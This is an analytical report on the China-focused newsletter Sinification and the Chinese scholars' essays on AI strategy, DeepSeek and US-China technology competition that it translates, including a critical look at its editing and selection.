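# Thomas des Garets Geddes and Sinification: Chinese Thinkers on AI in Translation

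## Who Thomas des Garets Geddes is and how Sinification works

Thomas des Garets Geddes is a China analyst who founded and edits Sinification, an English-language newsletter that translates and summarises writing by Chinese scholars and commentators, most of it intended for readers in China. The writers it features are largely establishment intellectuals, who publish inside China's political system. Many work at state universities and think tanks, and some advise officials. The range of views they express in public, which this report calls elite opinion, is distinct from both government policy and popular opinion. The newsletter began with foreign affairs, which is still its main subject, but since 2025 it has also carried a fair amount of Chinese writing on artificial intelligence, including several full-length essays.

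Thomas des Garets Geddes is an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security institute in London. According to his RUSI profile, he took a BA in Chinese Studies at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London and an MSc in Sociology at Oxford, where he focused on Chinese nationalism. From 2006 to 2012 he ran an online retail business based in Europe and China. He has also worked as an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. His training is in Chinese society and politics rather than computing, and the same is true of most of the authors whose AI essays Sinification translates.

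### From a one-man newsletter to a staff

Sinification started in the autumn of 2022. Its third edition, from around the time Rishi Sunak became Britain's prime minister, contained five short items. In the first, the Chinese chip consultancy ICWise wanted Beijing to answer US export controls with "strong" measures.

By the end of that year, des Garets Geddes did not know where to take the project. In Sinification (2022), he told readers that it had no funding, that a possible arrangement with a research institute had not worked out, and that he most needed a part-time assistant or some volunteers to help translate. He considered asking for optional subscriptions but did not expect much from them. He wrote that Sinification was "a very niche product" and would remain one.

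In a note above the 2025 issue *Going Global*, by Liu Shaoshan, Thomas des Garets Geddes credits Jordan Schneider, who edits the US-China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, with support that let Sinification secure funding "when it needed it most". The *Sinification* entry in the Ford Foundation's grants database lists $352,648 for August 2025 to July 2028. That is about $118,000 a year, or very roughly enough to pay two analysts at the rates Sinification advertised in September 2025 (£35,000 to £55,000, full-time equivalent).

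The bylines also changed, though slowly. Des Garets Geddes had the sole byline on nine of the twelve issues that *Sinification* published between early July and early September 2024. He shared one with Daniel Crain, and Jacob Mardell, another former MERICS analyst, had the byline on the other two. In January 2026, *Sinification* began a partnership with Sinocism, Bill Bishop's widely read China newsletter, and it now prepares monthly editions for Sinocism's subscribers. By November 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter listed 240 issues of *Sinification*, at a rate of two a week. It listed des Garets Geddes as executive director, Mardell as lead analyst and James Farquharson, who studied late-Qing history at Peking University, as research analyst.

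According to its own description, reproduced on Newsletterly's *Sinification* page, the newsletter has over 10,000 readers in 150 countries, all "China watchers", including diplomats, policymakers, academics and journalists. In the same description, the newsletter promises to be non-partisan and independent.

### One issue taken apart

In September 2025 Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, published an essay in one of the university's journals titled "Sino–US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". Sinification ran it as *China's AI Strategy*, with the subtitle "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", a phrase of Mao's that Di uses once, to describe how free Chinese models win over foreign developers. Under the headline the editors put one of Di's most aggressive sentences, a call to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure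 to get other countries onto Chinese AI. Both choices fairly reflect the essay's conclusion, but together they make it look more combative than the full text, which spends about half its length on a stock-market bubble and mass unemployment.

An introduction comes next. Des Garets Geddes often asks an outside specialist to write it and adds a signed line of thanks. For Di's essay he asked Rebecca Arcesati, a former colleague who works on Chinese technology policy at MERICS. Di predicts that America's AI bubble will burst, and her introduction also points out that China may have a bubble of its own. Other guests have included the Oxford international-relations scholar Rosemary Foot, who introduced Zhang Yunling's *China and the World*, and the podcast host Kaiser Kuo, who introduced *Killing Freedom in the Name of Freedom*, a debate about Donald Trump's attack on Harvard.

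Ten key points then summarise the essay, followed by a quotation and a profile of the author. The profile gives Di's year of birth (1976), his posts, his three degrees (all from Renmin) and his spells as a visiting scholar or lecturer in Paris, Durham, Brussels and Washington. It also mentions "frequent exchanges" with officials at the state planning commission, the foreign and industry ministries and the Communist Party's International Liaison Department. The profile may be the most valuable part of the issue for foreign readers, who can't easily tell whether a Chinese professor is marginal or consulted by ministries. But regular contact with officials doesn't show that any of them took his advice.

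In the translation, Paddy Stephens puts the Chinese in brackets after phrases where the choice of English matters, so that readers who know Chinese can check it. For example, Di writes that dreams of superintelligence give the US tech sector a placebo (安慰剂), an ordinary word that Stephens translates with the internet slang "a dose of copium". Elsewhere Di predicts "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配), meaning that governments will pay off whoever makes the most trouble. The Chinese is a pun on the socialist formula "distribution according to labour" (按劳分配), which is lost in English.

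Notes in the text explain allusions, such as a term from Liu Cixin's science fiction, and flag problems. Di quotes an unnamed American strategist as saying that America will rely on Chinese Americans to defeat the Chinese, and the team notes that it could find no public source for the line. Liu places the first meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, in San Francisco, and a note corrects this to San Diego.

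The key points can omit important parts of the text below them. Di spends a paragraph claiming that Chinese people have an inborn ethnic gift for mathematics, which he likens to a supposed gift of Black people for sprinting and basketball. The summary reduces this to a remark about attracting and retaining talent. A reader who stops there learns Di's strategy but misses much about what sort of thinker he is.

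### Who translated and introduced the AI texts

The AI essays use some terms without defining them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. AI Plus is China's policy of using AI across industries and services. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run; the translations usually call such models "open-source". DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, changed foreign estimates of Chinese AI.

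Most of the newsletter's AI material is in four texts from 2025, and des Garets Geddes is not credited as the translator of any of them. Stephens translated Di's essay, which urges China to win over third countries with cheap AI, and a text by Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher and entrepreneur who wants China to spread its AI through open code and technical standards. Schneider wrote the introduction to Liu's text. ChinaTalk ran the translation of Liu as *China's AI Gambit* and presented it as a guest translation by des Garets Geddes, but Stephens is credited further down the same page, so ChinaTalk's description is best read as a credit to the newsletter.

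Sinification labels its English version of *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* a "lightly edited machine translation", but the text has the same bracketed Chinese and explanatory notes as the human translations, so somebody went through it carefully. In it, Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, argues that China should play to its strength in scaling up existing technology. Farquharson introduced the piece.

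The last of the four, *Sinicising AI*, reprints, with permission, an interview that Orange Wang and Wendy Wu conducted with the political scientist Zheng Yongnian for the *South China Morning Post*, Hong Kong's main English-language newspaper. Zheng argues that Chinese AI needs Chinese social science behind it. Farquharson again wrote the introduction. Unlike Di, Liu and Huang, who were writing in Chinese journals for a Chinese audience, Zheng knew that foreigners would read him, so it would be a mistake to treat his interview as a domestic conversation.

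Of these four, Liu, Huang and Zheng all hold posts in Shenzhen, the technology hub next to Hong Kong, while Di works in Beijing. Liu's and Huang's essays both appeared in the *Greater Bay Area Review*, where Zheng publishes often, and Huang cites Zheng's book on China's "middle-technology trap". Agreement among the three in Shenzhen is therefore weaker evidence of a national consensus than it looks.

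### The monthly digests

Since autumn 2025, much of Sinification's coverage has been shorter. Its *September 2025 Digest* (2025) introduced a monthly round-up that gives each text one dense paragraph, usually about a hundred words, with the author's position, the Chinese outlet and the date. That issue's AI section had four entries, on subjects from fertility to workers' rights. The digests widen the sample considerably and bring in economists, historians and company executives who would probably never get a full translation.

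The summaries also compress a great deal, which can obscure a writer's meaning. The first edition for Sinocism, *China's Policy and Intellectual Debates* (2026), summarised the Fudan scholar Meng Weizhan as saying that Trumpism is "a product of liberal values pushed to their extreme". A comment under that edition, on Sinocism (2026), supplied the full Chinese paragraph, in which Meng wrote that liberal values, once pushed too far, provoke a backlash, and that Trump is that backlash. The summary is compatible with this reading but doesn't make it explicit.

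By July 2026 the team was using AI to help draft summaries. According to a note in Sinocism's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), editors chose the texts, decided which points to stress and in what order, and revised each summary before publication.

### Censorship, selection and the case for reading anyway

The main objection to drawing conclusions from this sample is that it has been filtered several times. Censors block some of what Chinese authors write, the authors hold back more themselves, and a foreign editor then picks from what is left.

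Sinification has itself published plenty of evidence for the first two. Matt Ferchen, who introduced Liu Tao's *Life as a Young Chinese Scholar*, expects young academics to adapt to "demoralizing constraints", including political and ideological ones, as their seniors did. Zheng complains in *Sinicising AI* that one type of Chinese think tank approves whatever the government asks it to look at. The Shanghai historian Xu Jilin, in *Xu Jilin on China's Intellectuals and the Rise of the Private Sphere*, places his hope for the future mainly in China's private sphere rather than its public one. If he is right, some of the most important thinking will never reach a journal that anyone could translate. Occasionally the Chinese side also checks the English text, as when the political scientist Tang Shiping reviewed the translation of the Zhang interview and gave permission to publish it. This presumably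 catches errors but makes the translation less independent.

The editor's filter is easier to observe. Des Garets Geddes describes the newsletter's aim as showing the world as establishment intellectuals see it, but his description includes no rule for choosing among them. The closest thing to a rule is a note at the foot of Sinification's *October Digest*, which tells readers to expect voices from "conservative hawks and state propagandists to moderate and liberal thinkers" and to keep that diversity in mind. Two pieces from the summer of 2024 show this range. "Liberating Taiwan by Force According to Prof. Jin Canrong" appeared in July, followed four days later by the economist Yao Yang's advice not to retaliate against European tariffs. Both positions are pointed, and an editor who wants people to open the email will tend to prefer such positions to dull ones.

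Chinese commentary on AI in July 2026 dealt with Xi Jinping's new international AI organisation and with a Chinese model said to rival American ones. Mardell writes in that month's digest that much of it was "boilerplate", so the team passed it over and included two pieces that "resist triumphalism". This is sensible editing, but a reader who counted the AI entries for July would conclude that Chinese commentators are modest about their country's progress, when the team chose these two pieces because they stood out. Readers can use Sinification to establish that a named scholar at a named institution argued something in print on a given date, but not how common the argument is.

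Des Garets Geddes answers the objection in the description on Newsletterly. He accepts that China's political system is opaque, that it restricts information and research, and that its officials are hard to engage with. He argues that these conditions "demand new approaches" to understanding where the country is going, and that reading its establishment intellectuals is one. In an interview with Strategic Translation, another translation project, a China watcher explains why these intellectuals in particular are worth reading. Party documents are vague and full of special vocabulary. Establishment intellectuals are free to think only "within certain limits", but they work inside the system and know how to interpret its language, and they sometimes add detail to an official phrase.

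This seems right, and the limits are wider than an outsider might guess. In the January 2026 digest, Feng Yujun of Peking University advises Beijing to reassess its alignment with Russia. Farquharson mentions in his introduction to *China's AI Moment*, a second essay by Di, that the Renmin professor Wang Wen has suggested dismantling the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Such disagreement is informative because it carries some risk for the author. Silence is much harder to interpret, since translated authors may not question the Party's own control over AI because none of them objects to it, because none could print the objection, or because the editors chose other pieces that week.

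## How China should compete with the United States in AI

In the autumn of 2022, just after Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips, the consultancy ICWise called for "strong" measures in Sinification's *Chip War*. By 2025, the writers Sinification translated on AI were less interested in retaliation than in how China could benefit from a long contest. Liu Shaoshan, Di Dongsheng and Huang Ping each proposed a strategy that year, but they disagree about what would count as success.

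### Liu Shaoshan: spread the code, and the standards with it

Liu, the robotics entrepreneur, starts from a remark by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the race between the two countries would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. Liu agrees, and he thinks the United States has already shown how to achieve such adoption with TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet.

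In March 1982 the US Defence Department made TCP/IP the standard for military communications. Any machine on its network that hadn't switched by 1 January 1983 would lose its connection. Meanwhile the Pentagon's research agency paid Stanford, Berkeley and the contractor BBN to write versions for the main types of computer, and Berkeley released the code publicly as part of its Unix operating system. American engineers then took many of the leading roles in the bodies that maintained the protocol. In Liu's view, this is how the United States exported a technology while keeping the power to decide how it would change.

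He derives four levers from this history: technology, open source, standards and talent. He matches them to the groups in Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sets out a theory of how new things spread from enthusiasts to the reluctant.

The enthusiasts want the best technology, so China has to match American models. Liu thinks it nearly has. He cites tests in which DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, programming and reasoning. He also rates China highly in embodied AI (AI that controls robots and vehicles), because the country makes the components at scale and its local governments support large trials.

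Early adopters want something they can run and modify, which open source gives them. Liu is much less satisfied with China's position in open source. Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, had more downloads and citations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, than all Chinese open models combined. He wants a "Chinese Hugging Face" that covers everything from training a model to deploying it, and a state fund to help Chinese universities and companies take part in international technical bodies.

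The next group waits for a standard. China could try to set one through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but an American institute runs the secretariat of the main AI committee there, and a Chinese expert leads only one of its five working groups. Liu would still seek influence in such committees but rely on them less. Under an approach he calls "code-as-standard", Chinese firms would write their standards into open code and into the machines they sell in emerging markets, so that customers adopt the standard when they buy the product.

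Liu wants Chinese engineers to reach the slowest adopters by teaching, founding companies and setting up laboratories in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. He asks the state to fund this alongside its schemes for bringing scientists home, one of which recruited him.

The TCP/IP precedent seems weaker than Liu suggests. The flag day worked because the Pentagon controlled the network and could cut people off, and Beijing has no such power over a developer in Jakarta. A communications protocol is also useful only if other people use the same one, whereas a company can often swap one language model for another easily. The plan looks better for robots, where the software is tied to particular hardware and switching is expensive. Robots are also Liu's own field, and he works on AIRSHIP, the project he names as a vehicle for Chinese standards.

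### Di Dongsheng: grab users while America waits for AGI

Di, the political economist at Renmin University, wants China to win. He likens American AI developers to Daoists in pursuit of immortality. They expect a general-purpose model to have a moment of enlightenment, the "singularity", after which it would improve itself and outclass every rival. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who gets better at one trade after another. Chinese firms use AI in mines, ports and hospitals, and even on battlefields, he writes, and they rely on revenue from customers rather than on telling stories to investors.

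His evidence for this contrast is thin. Most of it comes from an invited visit to one company, MegaRobo Technologies, which automates laboratories and factories and has a robotic café. He admits that DeepSeek and some others are also working on general-purpose AI. But they release their models openly, and he thinks this stops American companies from building a monopoly.

Di compares the American AI boom to the internet bubble of 1999, which he saw up close as a graduate student pitching a company that would sell "effective clicks" to websites. He argues that most well-known AI companies other than Nvidia, which sells the chips, have little prospect of profit, and that Nvidia and its big customers are bound together in a loop of debt, valuations and orders. He also says that some firms, which he doesn't name, have found writing code with AI less efficient overall than having programmers write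 it by hand. He expects low American interest rates to keep the boom going for a while, and the bubble to burst sometime during the 2026–2030 five-year plan. He advises investors to start selling AI shares and to hold gold, silver and renminbi.

The strategy rests on chips, energy, talent and data. Di argues that badly designed American sanctions pushed China into building its own chip supply chain. China had been retreating since 2017, but its rejection of Nvidia's cut-down chips showed that the two sides had reached a stalemate, and he thinks China will probably counterattack within five years. (Retreat, stalemate and counterattack are the stages of Mao's theory of protracted war.) Chips also need electricity, and American generation has grown slowly for years. If the United States follows the Democrats and builds solar, wind and batteries, it will depend on supply chains that China dominates.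 Di doesn't explain what constrains the Americans if they burn gas instead.

He is more worried about talent, because better algorithms come from better people and American salaries attract China's best. He thinks this could decide the whole contest. For some time, he expects the United States to have fewer but stronger researchers than China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) give some support to this worry in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, where they describe enduring American strength in AI "built on Chinese talent".

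Di argues that data and cash flow matter most in the end. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and whichever country's AI gathers their data and earns money from them will improve faster. He therefore wants a "land-grabbing" drive in third countries. China would offer self-driving cars, household robots, teaching assistants, surgical systems and even military systems as cheaply as possible, at a loss if necessary, and back them with subsidies and diplomatic pressure.

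Di's plan has two problems. He praises Chinese firms for supporting themselves with revenue from customers, but then proposes that they win foreign markets by losing money. He also wants to use free open-source models to attract users for their data and payments, but a company in Brazil that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines sends neither to China. The plan works better for cars, robots and hosted services, which can stay connected to the seller.

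### Huang Ping: "not losing" is enough

In the essay that Sinification published as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping argues that the United States wants to win and that China should not copy this aim. For China, he says, "not losing" would count as a win. He thinks it should keep pace in the most urgent technologies, avoid falling a generation behind, and stop trying to catch up in every field.

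He would settle for a draw even though he writes that the winner may set the "underlying operational logic" of the future economy, of international politics and even of human values. This is a little odd. He probably associates American victory with a single set of "universal values" and prefers a world of "plural civilisations", which China can have without winning.

Huang also thinks a draw is what China can realistically get. He says China followed American research until about 2019, then took a different path by building AI into particular industries, and since 2024 has been in the same technological generation as the United States. As one example, he says Huawei's Ascend 910B chip has about 90% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in running trained models, at a lower cost. But he lists the A100 among the chips of the previous stage, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds.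 His team's interviews with laboratories and companies in southern and eastern China also gave a much less optimistic picture than the public debate, with most industries still at a "medium" level of technology.

To explain why, he turns to the Needham question. Joseph Needham, a British biochemist and historian of China, asked why modern science arose in the West when China had for centuries been better at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. Huang accepts the answer of Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua University, that Chinese culture lacked a tradition of seeking knowledge for its own sake but had a very strong tradition of learning for practical use. China is therefore relatively weak at going from "0 to 1", or making original breakthroughs, and strong at going from "1 to 10", or improving, scaling up and selling what already exists.

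Much of his policy depends on this answer. James Farquharson's introduction mentions a rival explanation from the economist Justin Yifu Lin, who blamed the imperial civil service examinations for holding back potential innovators. If bad institutions caused the weakness, China could reform them and might get more breakthroughs for its money, but a larger research budget won't soon change the cause if it is a cultural habit many centuries old.

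Huang wants the state to stop overspending on basic research. He says that applied projects labelled as basic research already take large sums and produce papers that never reach a factory. He also argues that although foreign governments block technologies, nobody can block access to basic knowledge. That argument may hold for physics, but it is weaker for AI, where the leading American companies publish little about how they train their best models.

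Huang wants the state to act as a customer instead. Hospitals, schools, transport systems and state-owned companies in energy, communications, aviation and defence would buy Chinese AI products, including immature ones, and their experience using them would help the makers improve them. The government would otherwise leave technical choices to the market, and state-owned firms would not compete with private ones. Huang would also give local officials more freedom to back promising companies, as Shenzhen did with the carmaker BYD. He concedes that this invites corruption but thinks paralysed local government is a worse problem.

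Finally, he warns against "technological nationalism", the habit of sorting every model, chip and robot by its country of origin. He thinks it hurts China more than America, because foreign markets rarely exclude American AI by default, while Western countries and some developing ones often reject Chinese AI on security or ideological grounds. He recommends what Zheng Yongnian calls "unilateral" openness, which for AI would include joint research and shared ownership with foreign partners.

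Events have supported this diagnosis. In July 2026, Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials and American AI companies were among those pushing a growing US campaign to ban Chinese open-source models. Liu's and Di's proposals both depend on foreigners being free to choose Chinese AI, but neither writer says much about what China should do if foreign governments forbid it.

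### Where the three disagree

Only Huang wants parity. Di wants victory, and Liu, in milder language, wants China to rise from "participant" to "rule-maker". In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, which means China is succeeding by Huang's standard but not yet by Di's. Raschka put the best American open-weight model at about six months behind, so Liu's complaint about Llama is out of date, though Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub are still American.

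All three would spend public money, Di on subsidies to win users abroad, Liu on standards work and overseas posts, and Huang on orders from public bodies at home. Huang's approach is less of a free market than he makes it sound, because a hospital told to buy immature AI is also subsidising it. The advantage of his approach is that the firm has to deliver something a customer tries to use.

Di welcomes a separate Chinese chip industry, but Huang warns against seeking full independence in technology and supply chains. Liu wants a Chinese platform but would also publish Chinese code on GitHub and Hugging Face, so American restrictions could disrupt part of his plan.

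Liu and Di also draw nearly opposite lessons from the large share of Chinese researchers in American AI. Liu cites a 2023 report by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of top AI researchers in the United States came from China, against 37% from the United States. He counts this as a foundation for Chinese influence, while Di sees these researchers as people China is losing.

### The Jensen Huang affair

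In November 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, faced allegations that he had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, and that she worked for Chinese intelligence. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang scandal*, a *Newsweek* newsletter, Tatlow and Feng (2026) noted that he had admitted an affair without saying with whom, and that Alice Huang's role was unclear. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened.

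Beijing called the spying claims "purely unsubstantiated", Ng (2026) reported in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* for *The Straits Times*. *One Scandal, Four Agendas* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Chairman Rabbit, a popular Chinese commentator, called the affair a "witch hunt" against Chinese technology leaders. Sinification ran Huang Ping's piece under the title *Why the Jensen Huang Scandal Is China's Opportunity*. In an introduction that Reletter reproduces, the newsletter singles him out because he skips past the spying claims, which most Chinese commentary had denied or mocked.

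Experts quoted by Zhang (2026) in *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, an article in the state-backed *Global Times*, also saw a possible gain for China, saying that tighter American controls could prompt more homegrown innovation. The analysts in Ng's report expected the controls to spur innovation in domestic chips but put more pressure on Chinese AI firms in the short term. AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026), a commentary from a conservative think tank in Washington, takes the opposite view and asks whether Jensen Huang's support for China's AI ambitions will return with him.

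The affair was probably an opportunity for some in China but not for others. A chipmaker such as Huawei gains if customers fear losing Nvidia, while an AI developer who needs computing power this year loses. Hilton's December 2026 essay for *Prospect*, *Jensen Huang*, describes alarm in China at the thought of losing Nvidia's software, which a reported 1.5 million Chinese developers have signed up to use. The reinstatement only partly eased that fear. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reported that Washington was tightening access to advanced chips at the same time, and that Chinese state-backed media had renewed their calls for self-reliance.

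### Di's forecasts a year later

Di's account of the chip contest has held up fairly well. Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China in January 2026, but by May Nvidia had not sold any there, Semafor reported, and Chinese companies were increasingly using domestic chips. That month Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). But the Chinese supply chain is still far from sufficient. Hilton cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that smuggled American chips may supply as much as a third of China's AI computing power. This looks like the stalemate Di described, with no counterattack yet.

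Di's claim that Chinese companies "uniformly" choose open source no longer holds. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals". Open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are still common among Chinese developers. But each company chooses openness for commercial reasons, and a company with a model good enough to sell has less reason to give it away. Di's strategy treats these decisions as if they were national policy.

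Di's doubts about AI coding have not held up well. By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). The same report partly supports Di, since the company saw no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But the company would be unlikely to let AI write most of its code if its programmers worked faster by hand.

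He hedged more on the singularity, which he said "may never arrive". He suggested that AI's abilities might keep approaching the goal without reaching it. Almost any result short of a singularity fits such a curve, but the curve would lead one to expect slowing progress, and progress hasn't slowed. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, scored above the existing trend on an index that combines many benchmarks, as Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026". Later that month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported the proof in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". These results fall short of a singularity, but they are hard to reconcile with Di's view that the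 dream of superintelligence does little more than comfort American companies.

The bubble forecast is a separate matter, because shares can crash while the technology keeps improving. Di himself calls the internet of the 1990s a real breakthrough, and that bubble still burst. AI shares did fall sharply in the autumn of 2026. According to "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month..." (24/7 Wall St., December 2026), the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year" (November 2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Di had expected a crash for similar reasons. He had suggested that a loss of faith in superintelligence might trigger it, and the Riemann proof came out in the middle of the slump.

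So far the drop is much smaller than the one Di had in mind. He notes that the Nasdaq index eventually lost more than 70% after the internet bubble. "U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens..." (Xinhua, December 2026) puts the index at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, which is roughly 12% below its October record. That was still higher than in September 2025, when Di advised investors to start selling. His forecast runs to 2030, so he may yet be right about the crash, but anyone who sold on his advice has missed some gains.

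## DeepSeek and whether Chinese AI should think differently

Di Dongsheng and Huang Ping treat the success of DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out on 20 January 2025, as evidence that China can compete with the United States. Zheng Yongnian agrees that it is a success but thinks DeepSeek spreads Western concepts just as ChatGPT does.

### First reactions

DeepSeek surprised people in China too. China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024, according to *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a ChinaTalk issue with notes from a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors. Many people online saw R1 as a blow to American dominance, ThePrint reported in *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese* (2025). The country's leaders, also "seemingly surprised", invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and urged local governments to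 deploy AI faster, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found.

Others were less enthusiastic. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer writes that R1 was no miracle, because by 2024 or 2025 any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached that level by a well-known route. Chen (2025), in *What Insights Does DeepSeek Offer for China's Economy?*, hoped the breakthrough would draw Chinese companies into basic research so that they would not always be followers. Seven months later Huang Ping drew a different lesson and advised the state not to overspend on basic research.

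According to Lu's summary in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, the editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, an influential intellectual journal, argue that DeepSeek and the socialist system behind it offer a humane alternative to AI controlled by American capital. Jeffrey Ding, who edits the newsletter that ran the translation, found some of the comparisons "overly crude". DeepSeek's ownership also complicates the argument. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, its backer is High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm and has about $8 billion in assets, and the same man runs both companies.

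Sinification spent much of that winter on Donald Trump's return to office. In its *Trump Tracker* (2025), published about a month after the inauguration, Jacob Mardell described the mood among Chinese commentators as "cautious, but quietly confident". He traced this to a belief that the East is rising and the West declining, and to eight years of preparation for American trade pressure, though he also wondered how much of the confidence was a performance. Both sources of confidence are older than R1, so DeepSeek probably strengthened an existing mood.

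### DeepSeek as proof of strength

Huang Ping places DeepSeek in history most precisely, dividing the AI contest into three stages. In the first, from about 2012 to 2019, American companies established the main methods and the chips to run them. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent used Nvidia's chips and Google's free software to build AI for jobs such as assessing financial risk and recommending products. In the second, from 2020 to 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Nvidia took more than 80% of the market for high-end AI chips. Baidu and Alibaba responded with their own general-purpose models, while Huawei aimed its Pangu models at industry and weather forecasting.

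The third stage began in 2024 with DeepSeek-V2. Huang says this model matched the best closed models, beat them in some areas, and cost much less to run because of its new architecture. In his view, the American lead shrank from a full generation to an advantage "within the same generation". He calls this a stalemate, in which the Americans can't stop Chinese progress in specialised applications and China can't soon overtake them in general-purpose models or chip design.

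V2 is an odd choice, because ChinaFile dates the excitement in American tech circles to its successor, V3, which came out at Christmas 2024 and "nearly matched" the top American models. Huang seems to have attributed to V2 the reception that V3 and R1 received. A bigger problem is that he doesn't say how large a gap counts as a generation, so it is hard to know what evidence would show the stalemate had ended.

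Still, he criticises scholars whose "blind" confidence leads them to think China could already sustain a separate global technology system. He also hopes that giving local governments more freedom will produce more companies like DeepSeek, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it is weak support for that policy.

Di attributes DeepSeek's success to talent. He writes that China's shortage of computing power pushed its researchers to compensate with better algorithms, and his main example is DeepSeek's "comeback" at the Spring Festival of 2025. This is plausible, since a company with few chips has a strong reason to use them well. But he also credits an ethnic gift for mathematics that he claims the Chinese have, and his evidence for it is anecdotal, consisting of photographs of Mathematical Olympiad winners and leading AI teams. Schooling could also explain who appears in them, as could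 the advantage of choosing six Olympiad contestants from a population of 1.4 billion. The engineer in Geopolitechs instead attributes R1 to money, skill and a known method.

Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan University's Centre for American Studies, is interested in DeepSeek mainly for how foreigners see it. In the August 2025 round-up that Farquharson (2025) introduced, Wu says that Western opinion is starting to notice China's resilience and technological gains, citing DeepSeek as an example, and that Wall Street is worried about the cost of American protectionism. He concludes that China will have the initiative in future negotiations.

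This is a marked change of tone from the earlier quotation in the *Trump Tracker*, where he said that China's main task over the next four years was to minimise its losses. But the tariff fight of that spring and summer came between the two statements, and the summary of his August article mentions DeepSeek only in a parenthesis, so it would be a stretch to say that the model changed his mind.

### Zheng Yongnian: a Chinese model with Western concepts

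Zheng's objection starts with the humanities and social sciences, which he thinks determine what a technology means to a society. He also thinks China took its social sciences from the West. Western scholars based their theories on Western experience, and in his view those theories have failed to explain Confucian civilisation, the Islamic world or India.

Language models make this worse, he argues, because of what developers put into them, which he calls the "feeding". The best papers in both the natural and the social sciences are in English. That includes the best work by Chinese researchers, since the journals that Chinese scholars respect most are Western. A model that learns from this scholarship will learn Western theory, whichever country builds it. Zheng therefore says that the way DeepSeek produces knowledge is "no different" from ChatGPT's. A Chinese scholar who uses either one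 to think about China gets Western concepts back. Zheng believes that AI is making knowledge converge, and that anyone who tries to build a Chinese knowledge system with such tools will find "a process of colonisation" very hard to avoid. (A knowledge system, in his sense, is the set of concepts and theories with which a society explains itself.)

Zheng gives the example of "civil society", a Western term that implies a society that stands apart from the state and often against it. He says China has never had such a boundary between state and society, and he proposes "active society" instead. If a student asked a chatbot why Chinese charities are weak, it would probably mention their lack of independence from the state, and Zheng would presumably reply that this judges China by a foreign standard. He may be right, but a student who had only the concept of an "active society" would find it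 harder to ask whether the state leaves charities enough room.

To change what AI learns from, Zheng wants Chinese scholars to keep Western methods, set Western theories aside, and develop new concepts from China's own records and experience, including the four decades of reform. One of his examples is Mao, who gave up the European idea of urban revolution after it had failed in China and turned to the countryside. Another is the sociologist Fei Xiaotong, whose *Peasant Life in China* applied Western methods to Chinese villages. Zheng expects the work to take far more than a year or two.

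He is scornful of the many universities and institutes that claim to have already built an "independent knowledge system", saying "they are talking to themselves". Some economics books, he says, merely replace "Western" with "Chinese" in the title. He points out that Chinese readers accepted Western theories because they found the logic convincing, and he wants Chinese theories to convince foreigners in the same way.

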